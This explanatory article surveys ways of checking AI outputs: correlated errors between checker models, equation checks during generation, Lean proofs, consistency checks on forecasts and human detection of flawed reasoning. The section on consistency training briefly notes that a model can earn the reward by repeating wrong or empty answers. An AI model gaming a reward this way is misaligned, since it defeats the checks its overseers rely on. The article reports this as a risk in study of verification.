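When two models check the same claims, p is the share of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If p is 10% for both models, the share of false claims that both accept is 1% when their errors are independent and 4.2% when r is 0.36. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that 4.2% to 3.3%, but halving p for both models while r stays at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

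The values 0.36 and 0.26 are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively. The team used probes to read each model's verdict from its internal numbers. False agreement was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind of probe, it was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

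The two studies tested different tasks. Lu and colleagues had models check full solutions written by a model, so a checker could favour reasoning like its own. Gorbett and colleagues used short claims that neither model had written. For checking solutions, a sufficiently accurate checker from another model family is still the better choice, but its agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Checking each step

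Small error rates add up in long tasks. A 50-step task succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5% of the time if each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and any error ruins the result. Catching and repairing half of the errors as they occur would raise the success rate to 77.8%.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that catches algebra errors without using another model. While a model writes its solution, the program picks out the equations and calculates both sides. If an equation contains letters such as x, the program tries several values for them. When the two sides differ, it deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a note, worded as if the model had written it, that the step is wrong and needs redoing. The note gives the two conflicting values but not the correct step.

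They tested three open models on 2,700 problems, five times each. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Answers right, no checks | Answers right, with checks | Problems right all five times, no checks | Problems right all five times, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4 | 68.0 | 29.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The solutions became only 6% to 7% longer, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so this takes far less computation than voting.

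Depending on the model, the checker found a violation in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it, and 21% to 51% of those came out right when it intervened. The second range overstates the method's benefit because it leaves out answers that went from right to wrong. Overall, the number of wrong answers fell by 1.8% to 14.9%.

The checker can't detect a misread question, a bad strategy or a correct calculation based on a false assumption. It can also reject a correct step. For example, √(x² + 2x + 1) = x + 1 is true in a problem where x is positive, but the checker tests the equation without the problem's conditions and may try −3, which makes the two sides 2 and −2. Elimelech and colleagues suggest similar checks for units in scientific calculations, totals in financial ones and data types in computer code.

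### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean applies the same idea to a whole mathematical argument. Someone translates the theorem into Lean's formal language, and a person or a model then writes a proof in it. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, so the check doesn't depend on the author's reliability. DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof, two AI systems for mathematics, use formal checking both in training and to guide their proofs.

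Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. With Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers, so a theorem about differences can change meaning when it is translated into Lean. A statement can also be trivially true. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no even primes greater than 2. A difficult conjecture can become just as easy to prove if a translator accidentally adds conditions that nothing can satisfy.

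Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so Lean still saves most of the work of checking. Formalising the argument takes more work than this reading, because it requires far more detail than a normal proof. For most questions in medicine or law, nobody knows how to write a formal statement whose proof would settle them.

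### Contradictions without an answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors on questions that have no available answer to check against. They asked related questions whose correct answers must be consistent with each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower number proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one.

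They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Rotating or mirroring certain positions doesn't change who should win, but it sometimes changed Leela's estimate of a player's chances, by up to 69%. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in only 0.6% of 200,000 positions.

The language models were much less consistent. The next table shows how often their forecasts broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the results when GPT-4 was prompted to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

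| Rule | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4, opposite question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Conditional probabilities fit together | 68.6 | 58.8 | 68.6 |

Random variation between repeats of the same question accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases, so it was not the main cause. Prompting the model to consider the opposite question fixed most violations of the first rule. Violations of the other two rules rose by five cases each, too few to show that the prompt did harm.

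Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions from criminal records. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. People can tell that something is wrong in these cases without knowing the right decision.

To compare different kinds of contradiction, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, calculated how much money someone could be sure of making by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that party wins. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The actual measure uses a market whose prices move as people bet. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, it is:

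inconsistency = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite score 0, and forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01. Forecasts of 1% and 89% score about 0.06. The last two pairs both miss a total of 100% by ten points, but a forecaster who gives 1% and 89% is in effect giving the same event both a 1% and an 11% chance, which is a more serious disagreement than 50% and 40%.

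Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, scores on some consistency checks had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, while scores on others were nearly useless for predicting it. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts improved on the targeted checks but not on other checks, and they did not become more accurate.

An answer can pass every check and still be false. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims contradict each other. If both models accept only the claim that 61 is larger, they are wrong, but their answers are consistent and agree. Contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers, after a correction for the models'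 tendency to say yes. The rest could be found only by knowing which claims were true.

### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also reduce contradictions by training models to avoid them, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to systems that search for documents and write an answer from them. In training, a model wrote four answers to each of six paraphrases of a question. Each answer earned more reward the more its wording overlapped with answers to the other paraphrases. Answers to short factual questions also earned a reward for being right.

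On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this raised agreement between Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 77.8% to 91.3%, and exact matches with the correct answer from 56% to 77%. The consistency reward also improved accuracy in the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, which reached 60% exact matches when trained on both rewards, compared with 54% for the accuracy reward alone. On two sets of open-ended questions, Llama trained without correct answers became more consistent, while its accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on one and fell from 61% to 59% on the other.

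A model can earn the consistency reward by repeating a wrong or empty answer. The researchers limited this on the open-ended questions by penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They also warn that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative than one that contradicts itself. Such training could also weaken voting and consistency checks, which rely on disagreement between answers and would miss an error if the model learned to repeat it every time.

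Another approach is to train models on the wordings that cause mistakes. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models answer wrongly. GPT-5 answered at least one of five paraphrases wrongly for 12% to 26% of the questions it had first answered correctly, depending on the question set and the size of the paraphrasing model. Some of these errors may come from random variation, or from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning but got past the language model checking them. Fine-tuning on the paraphrases made models more accurate on reworded questions.

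### Can people spot the flaw?

The last check is often a person reading the model's reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a situation and a model's argument about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Some arguments were sound, while others had a missing step, a contradiction or a reference to something that wasn't there. The researchers asked the participants and six vision-language models whether the reasoning contained an error.

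| Argument | People who reported an error (%) | Errors found by the six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | n/a |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 30–68 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 50–88 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 70–94 |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice, perhaps because readers fill them in or consider them too obvious to mention. They were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning the models had written themselves. Suppose ten of every 100 arguments have a missing step and the rest are sound. At the rates in the table, readers would find about four of the ten flawed arguments and wrongly object to 14 of the 90 sound ones.

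People who missed an error rated their trust in the model at 3.1 out of 7 on average, almost the same as the 3.2 from people who had read a sound argument. Those who noticed the error gave an average of 2.0. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of arguments that used words such as "might" and "perhaps", but in 40.5% of those that used words such as "clearly" and "definitely". These percentages are too low to cover only flawed arguments, so part of the difference may be that people mistakenly reported errors in fewer of the sound arguments when the wording was confident.

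The participants were online workers judging everyday moral questions, so a doctor or lawyer might do better in their own field. But the study asked them directly whether there was an error, which nobody does when a chatbot answers an ordinary question.

More specific instructions can help a model find missing steps, but they can also cause more false alarms. In a separate test, the detection rate rose from 31% with a general question to 79% when the prompt described the types of error. The checker wrongly flagged 20% of sound arguments in both cases. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker wrongly flagged half of the sound arguments.
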